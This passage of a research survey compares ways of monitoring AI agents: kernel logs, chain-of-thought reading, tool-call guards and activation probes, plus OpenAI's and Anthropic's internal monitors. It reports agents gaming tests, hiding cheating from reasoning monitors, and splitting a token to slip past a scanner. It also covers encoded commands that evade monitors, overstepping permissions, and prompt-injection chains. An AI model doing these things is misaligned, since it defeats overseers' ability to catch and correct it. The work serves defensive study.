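- In others the agent wrote harmful content to a file it was allowed to write. The kernel record contains the file's name and the fact of the write, and ActPlane does not inspect contents.
- The rest involved changes inside another service, such as an upload to a file server or an altered database. ActPlane had a suitable rule in these cases, but the agent reached the same result by a path without a hook.

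More hooks might fix the last kind, if they could interpret the service's protocol. Fixing the first two requires the text itself. A monitor at the model boundary has that text, since the model usually writes both the message and the file. In these cases, a monitor in that supposedly weaker position would have had better evidence than one in the kernel.

### Joining the two records

A monitor could combine the meaning visible at the model boundary with the effects visible in the kernel, but it would have to work out which of thousands of kernel events belong to which model response. AgentSight, described earlier (Zheng and colleagues), matches them using which program started which, the timing of events, and names or commands from the model's response that reappear in later system calls. It added an average of 2.9% to the running time of three programming tasks. Besides catching the staged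 prompt injection, it helped to identify an agent that kept repeating the same faulty web search, and members of a six-agent team that were waiting for files other members had locked.

An attacker could defeat each clue. If the agent schedules a job, the scheduler starts the program, which breaks the line of ancestry, and an hour's delay puts the program outside the timing window. A script that assembles a web address from fragments may not match anything in the model's text. Zheng and colleagues present case studies but no detection rate, so it isn't clear how often the links fail in ordinary use.

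Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems*, do report detection rates for a similar approach. Their system, AScope, combines both records into one graph, whose nodes are agents, programs, files and network addresses and whose links are the timed interactions between them. A language model marks sensitive items such as passwords. AScope scores an event higher if it involves such items, a critical operation or an untrusted address, then adds up the scores along chains of connected events, giving older events less weight. Another model checks the highest-scoring chains against the user's request and looks for sensitive data going to untrusted places and for unauthorised gains in privilege.

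The motivating example begins with a hostile instruction in an email. A planning agent then has a second agent fetch employees' addresses from a database and a third email them. The database query and internal emails look ordinary, and the phishing attack becomes apparent only when somebody traces these actions back to the original email.

The team built ten attack scenarios with 72 malicious nodes on 23 attack paths. AScope found 55 of the nodes, with 2 false alarms. It correctly reconstructed 13 of the paths and produced 3 false ones. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious items flagged). AScope's F1 was 85.3% for nodes and 66.7% for complete paths, so it was much better at finding pieces of an attack than at recovering the whole path.

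| Detector | Precision, nodes | Recall, nodes | F1, nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AScope | 96.5% | 76.4% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, a guardrail model | 43.1% | 30.6% | 35.8% |
| The same auditing model as AScope, given raw logs | 23.1% | 20.8% | 21.9% |
| G-SafeGuard, a detector for messages between agents | 6.5% | 19.1% | 9.5% |

The comparison with raw logs is the most useful because only the reconstruction differed, while the auditing model, policies and underlying records stayed the same. Without the reconstruction, F1 fell from 85.3% to 21.9%. Collecting both records evidently helps little if a model has to find the connections among roughly 2,000 log entries itself. The other two baselines were designed for different jobs, so their low scores are less informative.

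AScope did worse when it had no kernel records. Cai and colleagues tested it on recorded traces from AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection that contains only application-level evidence. They compared it with AlignmentCheck, a monitor that checks an agent's behaviour against the user's goal. Each monitor detected 284 of 288 successful attacks, but AScope raised false alarms on 22.7% of the other traces, compared with 9.8% for AlignmentCheck. Many of those traces contained an injection that had failed, and without records of the effects, AScope often couldn't tell a failed attack from a successful one.

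Ten scenarios are too few to predict how AScope would perform elsewhere, and all ten were attacks made by its developers. The analysis also took 52 to 197 seconds per scenario, depending on the model, so it is far better suited to investigating an incident afterwards than to deciding whether to block an action.

### Tests by other groups

Yusheng Zheng, Tong Yu and Andi Quinn worked on both AgentSight and ActPlane. The guardscope runs are an outside test of ActPlane, and their results were mixed. Other groups have not rerun the 190 traces, but several have studied related questions with their own software.

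The closest and largest test is by King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. They recorded 4,047 agent sessions, some with attacks and some without. For each session they kept an application record (the tool descriptions, the user's prompt and the agent's transcript) and a kernel record of system calls. They gave ten detectors the application record, the kernel record or both. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attack session above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

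On attack families that were not in their training data, seven of the ten detectors did best with both records, three with the kernel record alone, and none with the application record alone. Which single record was better varied greatly with the attack, as these averages from a test with familiar attack types show.

| Attack | Application record | Kernel record | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool quietly copies credentials to a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
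| Command injection | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Instruction planted in retrieved text | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Nudging the agent towards certain choices | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The first row repeats the stolen-credentials problem, because the transcript shows neither the reading nor the copying of the credentials. The third row is the opposite case, an attack that affects only text. A different team using different software produced these results, and they agree well with the ActPlane results, including the blind spots.

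Two features of the study may favour the kernel. King and colleagues counted a session as an attack only if their sensors recorded its effect, in some cases through a pattern of system calls. Several detectors also received the application record as counts, such as the number of tool calls, rather than as text. AUROC doesn't give a false-alarm rate at any particular setting, so readers can't work out a reviewer's workload from these figures.

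The study also shows that a well-placed monitor can still perform poorly. Falco is a widely used rule set for spotting suspicious activity on Linux servers. Its default rules, applied to the same kernel records, scored 0.57, barely better than guessing. One of the trained detectors dropped to 0.66 when the researchers switched to a different agent and harness, because it relied on the number of temporary files. Claude Code created these files in every session, but the new harness often created none.

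In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) examined apparently successful agents by recording their system calls and network traffic. They ran 77 tasks three times each with several models. In cases where all three runs passed the task's tests, the recordings showed activity unrelated to the task 18% of the time, and 7% of the time the agent had read the files used for grading. In a separate security test, fixed rules on system calls caught four of five categories of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. With only 50 runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 6%, far above what Axelsson's calculation would allow.

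*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is a narrower study that fills one of the gaps in AgentSight's method. In its test, an agent's script wrote a file and renamed it, and an unrelated program then read it. The ordinary application trace ended at the script. The study's kernel tool marks any file that an agent's programs write and passes the mark to any program that reads the file later, so it can follow the chain even when ancestry and timing don't link the programs. It recovered the full chain in all 30 runs on each of four setups, with a slowdown of 0.2% to 3.5%. However, the researchers scripted the chain in advance, and the tool misses some other ways of sharing data, including files that programs read through memory.

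Combining sources also worked best in *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a proposal for securing agents on high-performance computers. In four replayed attacks, a check on network traffic, an audit of file access and a strict sandbox each caught two. Analysing each agent separately caught none, because the agents had divided the attack so that each one's behaviour looked plausible. The proposed verifier, which combines several kinds of evidence and compares agents with one another, caught all four. Its designers chose the attacks, and four cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the failure of the separate analysis suggests that companies that monitor their agents one by one could miss attacks divided among them.

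All of these results favour adding kernel evidence. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) looked for its limit and found it in the files an agent keeps about itself, such as its memory, standing instructions and settings. An agent has to update some of these files in normal work. If an attacker tricks it into saving a false memory, the operating system records the same program writing to the same file as in a normal update.

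Chen and colleagues tried 23 kinds of tampering alongside four ordinary workloads. File permissions that blocked every tested way of making a change also blocked the corresponding legitimate updates, and looser permissions left another way to make the change. Detectors with broad coverage flagged a substantial part of normal activity, and more selective ones covered only some of the attacks. The researchers conclude that the system could record and attribute the changes, but the generic tools lacked the context to judge them. A monitor on the same machine might supply that context if it had access to what the agent writes and what the user asked for. Protected backups restored every corrupted file in the tests, as long as someone could identify a copy from before the attack.

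## Experiments on what the monitor reads

Most of the context that kernel tools lack is text that crosses the model boundary: the user's request, the tool calls, their results and, if the provider runs the monitor, the model's reasoning. A designer who puts a monitor at this boundary still has to choose how much of this text to give it. Extra text can make a monitor worse, as happened with Anthropic's classifier when it also received the agent's messages and tool results.

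### Reading the reasoning during training

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an early experiment on this choice. OpenAI was training a reasoning model, similar to its o1 and o3-mini, on programming tasks. Each task supplied an unfinished code project and rewarded the model for making the project's tests pass. The model sometimes earned the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it added a few lines that made the testing software skip every test. The model found two hacks that worked in nearly all the training tasks, and staff had to fix the flaws by hand.

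OpenAI used another model, GPT-4o, as the monitor, with only a simple prompt. One version read only the agent's actions, meaning its code edits and commands, and the other also read its chain of thought. The version that read the chain of thought caught far more hacks and missed almost nothing that the action-only version caught. The agent often stated its plan outright in the chain of thought, in phrases such as "Let's hack".

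OpenAI then tried lowering the model's reward whenever its reasoning set off the monitor. The model cheated somewhat less and solved more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating. In one example, the model reasons at length about how a counter in the program should behave and never mentions cheating. Its next edit removes the check from a test, so the test can no longer fail.

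The monitor in this second experiment read only the reasoning, because OpenAI wanted to study that signal in isolation. The penalty had changed what the model wrote about the cheating, but the cheating still required an edit to the file. That edit was in the action record, where another monitor could have flagged it. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

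### OpenAI's tests of monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), published that December, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour. OpenAI built 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, with three designs:

- **Intervention:** Researchers change something, such as adding a hint to a question, and test whether the monitor can identify why the model's behaviour changed.
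- **Process:** Experts choose a problem with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome property:** Researchers can measure some property of the result independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

The main measure, g-mean², is the share of true cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of clean cases it lets through (*Monitorability as a Free Gift*, 2026). A monitor that catches 80% of true cases and passes 90% of clean ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it passes no clean cases.

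This measure is useful for comparing sources of evidence, but it is a poor guide to a reviewer's workload. A monitor that catches 95% of bad actions with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% scores 0.949. If the false-alarm rate rises to 5%, the score falls only to 0.903, but in the earlier example with a million actions a day, false alarms would rise from about 1,000 to about 50,000.

In almost every setting, monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than with only the actions and final answers. Extra compute also helped monitors more when they could read the reasoning. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. One exception was Scruples, which tests whether the reasoning reveals that a model is trying to please the user. Monitorability was very low on that test.

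Because longer reasoning tends to be easier to monitor, a company can replace a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer. OpenAI found that this could make monitoring much easier with only slightly lower performance, but it takes more computing power, an extra burden OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

The final answer was a poor source of evidence. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", and found that monitors improved more when they read the reasoning behind the reply than when they read the reply alone. The reasoning therefore contained information that the reply left out, and a filter at the conversation boundary receives only the reply.

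### Results on 2026 models

In the December tests, two large training runs had left monitorability roughly unchanged. OpenAI warned that this might not last, and its results for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 were worse. The post *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's explanation that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than that of earlier models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as saying that monitors with the full context also did significantly worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol "across most output token lengths". Astra writing less therefore doesn't fully explain the decline, and giving monitors access to its actions didn't make up for it.

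*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models, but still found its reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic raised similar concerns, especially about its most powerful models. Astra can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Press reports linked this to a design that lets the model do more of its thinking internally, which OpenAI has not clearly confirmed.

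All three developers now publish some comparison of monitoring with and without the reasoning. These comparisons use different tasks, conditions and measures, so nobody can rank the developers' models from them. Other developers have begun to use OpenAI's tests, which makes comparison easier. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the Beam model matched GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size, on the process tests. Its researchers used one set of responses to select questions that a hint affected and a fresh set to calculate the score. Reusing the first set would have favoured questions on which the hint seemed to matter only by chance.

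One possible explanation for the decline is that newer models have more control over what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra had much more of this control than its predecessors. But *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on what researchers asked the models to do and which test they used, so developers can't measure control instead of monitorability.

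The evidence that reading an agent's reasoning helps a monitor is strong for the models of 2025, but the size of the benefit can change with each new model. A company that relies on that benefit would have to measure it again after every upgrade.

### Why reasoning is weaker evidence than a system log

Unlike a kernel record, the chain of thought comes from the agent being monitored, and it may not describe what led to the action. Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways it can fail to do so.

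The model may settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification. For example, the agent that deleted logs to hide a mistake might have written a sensible explanation about disk space. To detect this, researchers add something that measurably changes the answer, such as a hint, and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

In another case, the model needs the extra computation that comes with producing more text, but the words don't describe that computation. Researchers can test whether the words matter by altering or removing parts of the reasoning and measuring whether performance drops.

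The model could also hide information in its choice or order of words, which is called steganography. If rewording the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning makes the model perform worse, its performance probably depended partly on the exact wording.

No single test detects all three problems, and Davies and Bearman found that none of the three developers publishes results from a full set of tests. They also note that biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even if the model isn't trying to deceive it.

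A stated plan to cheat justifies an alarm, but finding no such plan is weak evidence that an action is safe. Kernel logs can give stronger evidence that something didn't happen. If a sensor covers every way of opening a file and records no access, the agent didn't open the file.

### When a hard task forces the working into the text

Defenders of chain-of-thought monitoring reply that a model can do only a limited amount of computation before each word, so on a hard enough task it has to write down intermediate steps, which a monitor can read. They attribute the failures in earlier experiments to easy questions that the model could answer without any reasoning.

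*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this reply with four models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families. In one task, the model had to diagnose thyroid disease from a patient's details and laboratory results. The researchers counted reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it.

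They then measured how much particular facts affected the diagnosis. Let p₁ be the share of correct answers when the prompt includes a fact, such as the patient's sex, and p₀ the share when it doesn't. If the model would still have got p₀ of the answers right without using the fact, then the fact influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

For example, if the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact influenced at least 10/50, or 20%, of the correct answers. The reasoning should mention that influence in at least 20% of the correct answers.

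The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses that required reasoning, and another clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

These results are possible because a task can require written reasoning about some facts but not others. Suppose the model has to convert the laboratory results into familiar units. It may need to write out the conversion, but it might then take the patient's age into account in a single internal step as it writes the diagnosis, so the effect of age doesn't appear in the text. A fact can also slightly bias many steps of written reasoning without any step being about that fact.

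Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when the model must spend many consecutive steps mainly on what the monitor is looking for. They think earlier experiments with nearly perfect detection were probably of this kind, but their own experiments didn't test it. If they are right, a monitor has a fair chance of finding a plan to locate credentials, copy them and cover the tracks, because such a plan takes sustained work. But when an agent orders parts, a slight preference for one supplier could affect the choice without appearing in the text.

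The models were fairly small and the tasks harmless, so the percentages don't carry over to leading agents. A doctor might also leave a patient's sex out of an explanation without hiding anything. The experiment still refutes the general claim that reasoning can be monitored whenever a task requires it.

### One tool call or the whole trace

Most deployers of closed models can't read the full reasoning, so in practice they choose between judging each tool call alone and judging it as part of a trace. Many unsafe calls look normal on their own. For example, a payment to the right supplier for the right amount is unsafe if the user only asked the agent to review the invoice.

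In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested whether guards, given the user's request and the earlier steps, can judge a proposed call before the harness carries it out. One set of traces, from the AgentHarm test, contains harmful user requests, and another, from AgentDojo, contains planted instructions. The last column below follows from the accuracy and detection rates that Mou and colleagues report.

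| Guard | Designed for | Unsafe calls caught, harmful requests | Unsafe calls caught, planted instructions | Harmless calls flagged, planted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Content filtering | 81% | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | Content filtering | 85% | 2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | General use | 96% | 100% | 62% |
| ShieldAgent | Agents | 96% | 97% | 54% |
| Safiron | Agents | 32% | 56% | 23% |
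| TS-Guard | Agents | 97% | 89% | 7% |

The content filters recognised openly harmful requests but missed most calls that carried out a planted instruction. The history contained the necessary evidence, so the fault lay in the filters rather than in where they were placed. GPT-4o and ShieldAgent instead flagged too many calls. Mou and colleagues found that a planted instruction in the history often made a guard flag harmless calls as well.

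TS-Guard, which the team trained to judge individual calls in context, gave the best balance. None of its training traces came from AgentHarm or AgentDojo, so the result doesn't just reflect memorization of those tests. Its false-alarm rate of 7% would still be far too high for ordinary work, although such work contains far fewer planted instructions.

As with ActPlane, the guard's explanations were useful. On AgentDojo, a GPT-4o agent completed 21% of users' tasks when the software stopped the run whenever TS-Guard detected an attack. The agent completed 43% when the software instead passed it TS-Guard's analysis and let it continue. About 1% of attacks succeeded either way.

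In *TraceSafe*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a harder test. They recorded successful, harmless runs, changed one step in each to introduce a known fault, and cut the trace off there. The 12 kinds of fault range from planted instructions and leaked passwords to calls to an outdated tool. The table shows results for a plain safe-or-unsafe question, and each figure is based on at most about 90 traces.

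| Model | Type | Detection rate across the 12 faults | Harmless traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Content filter | 0–100%, below 7% for ten faults | 2% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | Content filter | 0–40%, below 4% for eleven faults | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General model | 17–99% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General model | 27–100% | 61% |
| GPT-5 mini | General model | 79–100% | 83% |

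The paper concludes that general models consistently do better than specialised guardrails on traces. They catch more harmful traces, but on this question several also flagged most of the harmless ones, which makes the advantage much less impressive. The question itself caused some of the false alarms. When the researchers asked Qwen3-14B to choose among broad kinds of risk instead, its false-alarm rate fell from 86% to 16%. The same change barely helped Gemini 3 Flash, whose rate fell from 61% to 58%.

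Detection improved as traces grew longer, apparently because the models had more actual behaviour to judge and relied less on the tools' descriptions. Performance correlated strongly with skill at handling structured data (0.79) and hardly at all with resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. A guard that does well on conversations may therefore do badly on tool calls because it can't read them properly.

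These results favour giving a guard the trace, provided it has been trained or tested on traces. Neither table isolates the effect of the history, which would require giving the same guard the same calls with and without the history. *ATBench* (2026) labels each completed trace as safe or unsafe but doesn't label individual steps, so it can test a guard used for audits but can't show whether the guard would have stopped the harmful call in time.

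### Reading a model's activations

A guard model normally writes its verdict as text. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, found that the model's activations can contain better evidence than the verdict. They used pairs of traces with identical messages and an identical final call, but in one trace of each pair, the tool description lacked some information, such as the unit for an amount. Three guards' own safety scores ranked the two traces in each pair no better than chance. A simple calculation on the activations ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly inside the guards and 98% inside general models.

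Removing information about a tool that the agent never called had almost no effect, so the activations were not just responding to any gap in the text. The test shows that the information is present inside the model, but a missing unit is only a mild danger, so the test does not show that the model recognises serious harm.

Their detector, TACIT, works in three steps:

1. An existing open model reads the whole trace, including the tool descriptions, without writing an answer.
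2. The software takes the activations from one layer of the model at the end of the trace.
3. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on labelled traces, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the trace is unsafe.

The probe for Qwen3-4B has only 5,121 trainable parameters, and the model's own parameters, about four billion, stay unchanged. A more complex probe combines several layers. The table gives average results on six benchmarks. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe traces.

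| Detector | Macro-F1, benchmarks used in the probe's training | Macro-F1, benchmark left out of the probe's training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, a content filter | 38.4 | 40.8 |
| AgentDoG, a guard trained on agent traces | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| TACIT, simple probe | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| TACIT, several layers | 86.2 | 65.7 |

The first column uses new traces from benchmarks that the probe had seen part of in training. Most of TACIT's advantage disappears when the whole benchmark is new to the probe, which is closer to the situation of a company with its own tools and tasks. When the underlying model was Llama-3.1-8B instead, the simple probe scored 58.3 on new benchmarks and fell behind AgentDoG.

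Macro-F1 doesn't give a false-alarm rate, so a company would have to measure that on its own harmless traces. This takes a lot of data, because even if the probe raised no alarm on 3,000 of them, the true rate could still be about 0.1%. Speed is less of a problem, since TACIT took 40 milliseconds per trace, compared with 215 for Qwen3Guard.

A deployer could run TACIT without help from the agent's provider, because the activations come from the open model that reads the trace, not from the agent. TACIT receives the same trace as a text-based guard and makes better use of it, but it cannot detect anything the trace leaves out. A probe on the agent's own activations might find information that never reaches the text, but if the agent is a closed model, only its provider can run one.

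## Agents in use: what rules cover and what monitoring finds

Researchers wrote or provoked most of the violations in these experiments. The results help compare monitors, but they don't show what developers ask of their agents or how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. Some evidence exists on both, though most of it comes from companies describing their own products.

### What developers' instructions require

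Many software projects now include a file of instructions for coding agents, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the harness can pass to the model. *ActPlane*, which also tests its own enforcement tool, surveys these files in 64 popular GitHub projects as they stood on 23 May 2026. The researchers split the files into 2,116 statements and classed 64% of them as policies, which require, forbid or set conditions on something the agent does. The rest were descriptions, such as "The backend uses Express with TypeScript."

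They then sorted the 1,361 policies by what a check would need.

| What a check needs | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A judgement about reasoning or communication | 17% | "Always explain your reasoning before changes." |
| The contents of a file | 38% | "Prefer const over let." |
| A single command, file access or connection | 29% | "Never push to main directly." |
| Memory of several events | 16% | "Run the full test suite before committing." |

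A system could observe whether an agent follows policies of the last three kinds, which make up 83% of the policies. Only a small share of the policies need memory, but 81% of the projects had at least one that does.

Only 26.4% of the observable policies contained everything a rule would need to enforce them. "Never push to main directly" is one example, because it specifies both the operation and the branch. Another 64.2% needed project context. To enforce "Never modify upstream source code", for instance, somebody has to find out which folders hold the upstream code. The other 9.4% needed task context. Enforcing "Do not update dependencies without approval" requires checking whether the user has approved the update.

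The paper concludes that a fixed set of static rules can cover only the quarter of policies that are self-contained. That is true of rules a vendor ships to every customer, but project context changes slowly enough to be written into static rules. For example, a policy about upstream code becomes an ordinary static rule once somebody has recorded which folder holds that code. The paper's percentages imply that static rules without memory could cover up to about 60% of all policies if every project recorded its context this way.

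They also imply that very few policies about actions are ready to use. Most of the policies that need no further context concern the contents of files, and only about 80, or 6% of all policies, govern commands, file access or connections.

AI agents extracted and labelled the statements. A script confirmed that the extracts matched the files and left nothing out, other AI agents cross-checked the work, and people found no labelling errors in a sample of 100 statements. Even so, about 3% of all the statements could be mislabelled. The survey also counts every policy equally, whether it concerns code style or passwords.

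### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

A language model used as a monitor can read the user's request, so it has some of the context that a fixed rule lacks. OpenAI disclosed in March 2026 that it was running such a monitor on the coding agents its staff use. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the full conversation, including tool calls, their results and the agent's chain of thought. It reviewed each session within 30 minutes of the end, graded any problem by severity and passed suspicious cases to people. OpenAI said the monitor covered more than 99.9% of the agents' traffic, with the gap mainly in custom or local setups.

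Over five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of runs and raised moderate-severity alerts for about 1,000 conversations, many of them during deliberate tests by staff. That is at most about one alert per 10,000 runs, or roughly seven a day, which a small team could review. The flood of alarms in Axelsson's calculation therefore did not occur, at least at this severity, though the total doesn't separate real problems from false alarms. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

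Most of the behaviour OpenAI described was overeagerness. One agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried to get around the restriction by disguising suspicious content and assembling it in small steps, before switching to an approach the rules allowed. OpenAI's instructions to the model had encouraged this behaviour, and rewriting them made similar cases rarer but did not eliminate them. Other agents encoded commands to get past monitors, called other copies of the model to avoid restrictions, or tried to upload files to the public internet.

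Google DeepMind found much the same. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes a prototype that reviewed a million coding tasks after they had run. Most of the events it flagged came from agents that had misread a request or were too eager to fulfil it. The post names three measures of a monitoring system (the share of traffic covered, the share of misbehaviour caught and the time to respond) but gives no figures for them.

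Both companies' findings fit the comparison with insiders. They are weaker evidence that sabotage is absent, because a competent saboteur is what a monitor would be most likely to miss.

### Objections to OpenAI's system

Some critics asked why OpenAI would use its latest model to monitor itself, since a scheming model might choose not to report its own misconduct. One of the system's developers agreed that collusion was a concern, but thought the most capable models should do most of the monitoring for now, partly because the main problem was overeagerness to complete the task. Several monitors, including older models, read each run. This is a good answer for overeagerness but a less convincing one for scheming, because older models from the same company may share the flaw.

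Others questioned the evidence that the monitor worked. OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every case employees had reported independently, and had found more. But employees presumably report what is easy to notice, so this is weak evidence. The monitor also scored perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, although OpenAI acknowledged that the test was easier than real use in several respects. The company could not confidently measure how much the monitor missed in ordinary traffic. The number of alerts doesn't show what share of misbehaviour was caught, since a monitor that caught 95% and one that caught 10% could both have produced 1,000 alerts.

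The developer replied that current models' reasoning was easy to monitor, so an agent planning to evade detection would probably reveal the plan. It also said that testing the monitor against deliberate attacks was a priority. The first point has weakened since March, because OpenAI found Astra's reasoning less revealing than that of earlier models.

The coverage figure also needs qualification. In July and August 2026, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, with access to its code and the monitors' prompts. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) explains that they mainly studied how much agent activity OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could disable or subvert the monitoring. They found several new vulnerabilities.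 *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's coverage estimate as roughly 75% to 94%. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

The two coverage figures probably describe different traffic. OpenAI's March figure covered internal coding agents, and OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not applied to all training and other model runs that used tools. The 99.9% should therefore not be read as a share of everything OpenAI's agents did.

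Agents can also interfere with monitoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* reports that two internal coding tasks in October 2026 exposed ways to disrupt it. No safeguard automatically stopped either run, and OpenAI revised one of its checks afterwards.

### From reviewing runs to stopping them

A review after the session can't bring back a deleted database. OpenAI acknowledged in March that faster reviews would be more useful and might eventually allow actions to be checked before they happen. It has since added such checks for some actions and ways to interrupt others.

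In April, OpenAI added a check before execution to its coding agent, Codex. By default, Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. It needs approval to do anything outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate model that decides whether to approve these actions in the user's place. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

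This check works at an edge, so it has the same blind spot as other edge checks. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer can't see it. They recommend other kinds of monitoring for that risk.

After trouble with a model built to work alone for long periods, OpenAI added a monitor that can interrupt a run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one case in which a scanner blocked the model's action because it contained a login token. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and put them back together when the program ran, so the scanner never received the whole token. The model wrote in its reasoning and its messages to the user that it was doing this to get around the scanner, so a monitor with access to the whole run would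 have had plenty of evidence.

OpenAI stopped using the model internally and built a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it until the user has looked at the problem. When the company replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and it judged all the misses to be low in severity. That seems generous for at least one of them, in which the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop on the machine. The command failed only because it timed out.

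In August, OpenAI described another monitoring system, which covers training, tests that involve tools, and all use of Astra with tools. Small classifiers check the model's activations for every token (a short unit of text). They pass possible problems to larger models, which examine the actions, the available reasoning and the sequence of events. If the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Running the larger models on every token would presumably take far more.

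OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that were in place before the human response by October: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists blocking safeguards alongside monitoring. OpenAI has therefore partly moved from review to prevention. In Codex, an action that would leave the sandbox is checked before execution, while the monitors of whole runs can pause an agent only after it has started to go wrong.

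### Error rates for checks on tool calls

Anthropic has published more detailed error rates for its Claude Code classifier. The rates given earlier are for two stages combined. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. A slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter flagged.

| Check | Harmless calls blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Artificial data thefts missed (of 1,000) |
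|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only remove alarms. It cut false alarms about twentyfold but more than doubled the misses. The test included only 52 real overeager actions, so the true miss rate for them could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. False alarms do fairly little harm here, because the classifier returns its reason and the agent usually finds another way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Anthropic's software escalates to the user.

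OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions in a test of artificial cases. It refused 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection in three categories of attack, but 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say the additional misses were mostly actions that weren't serious enough to block. The reviewer also refused 0.9% of real requests that users had approved, though some of those refusals may have been correct, since users often approve requests without reading them. OpenAI and Anthropic tested different cases, so their results don't show which check is better.

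Anthropic also compared its classifier with 1,053 testers hired for a coding study. In each session, it replaced one approval request with one for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. That caveat applies less to the decline within sessions, which suggests that asking the user about every action is a poor safeguard.

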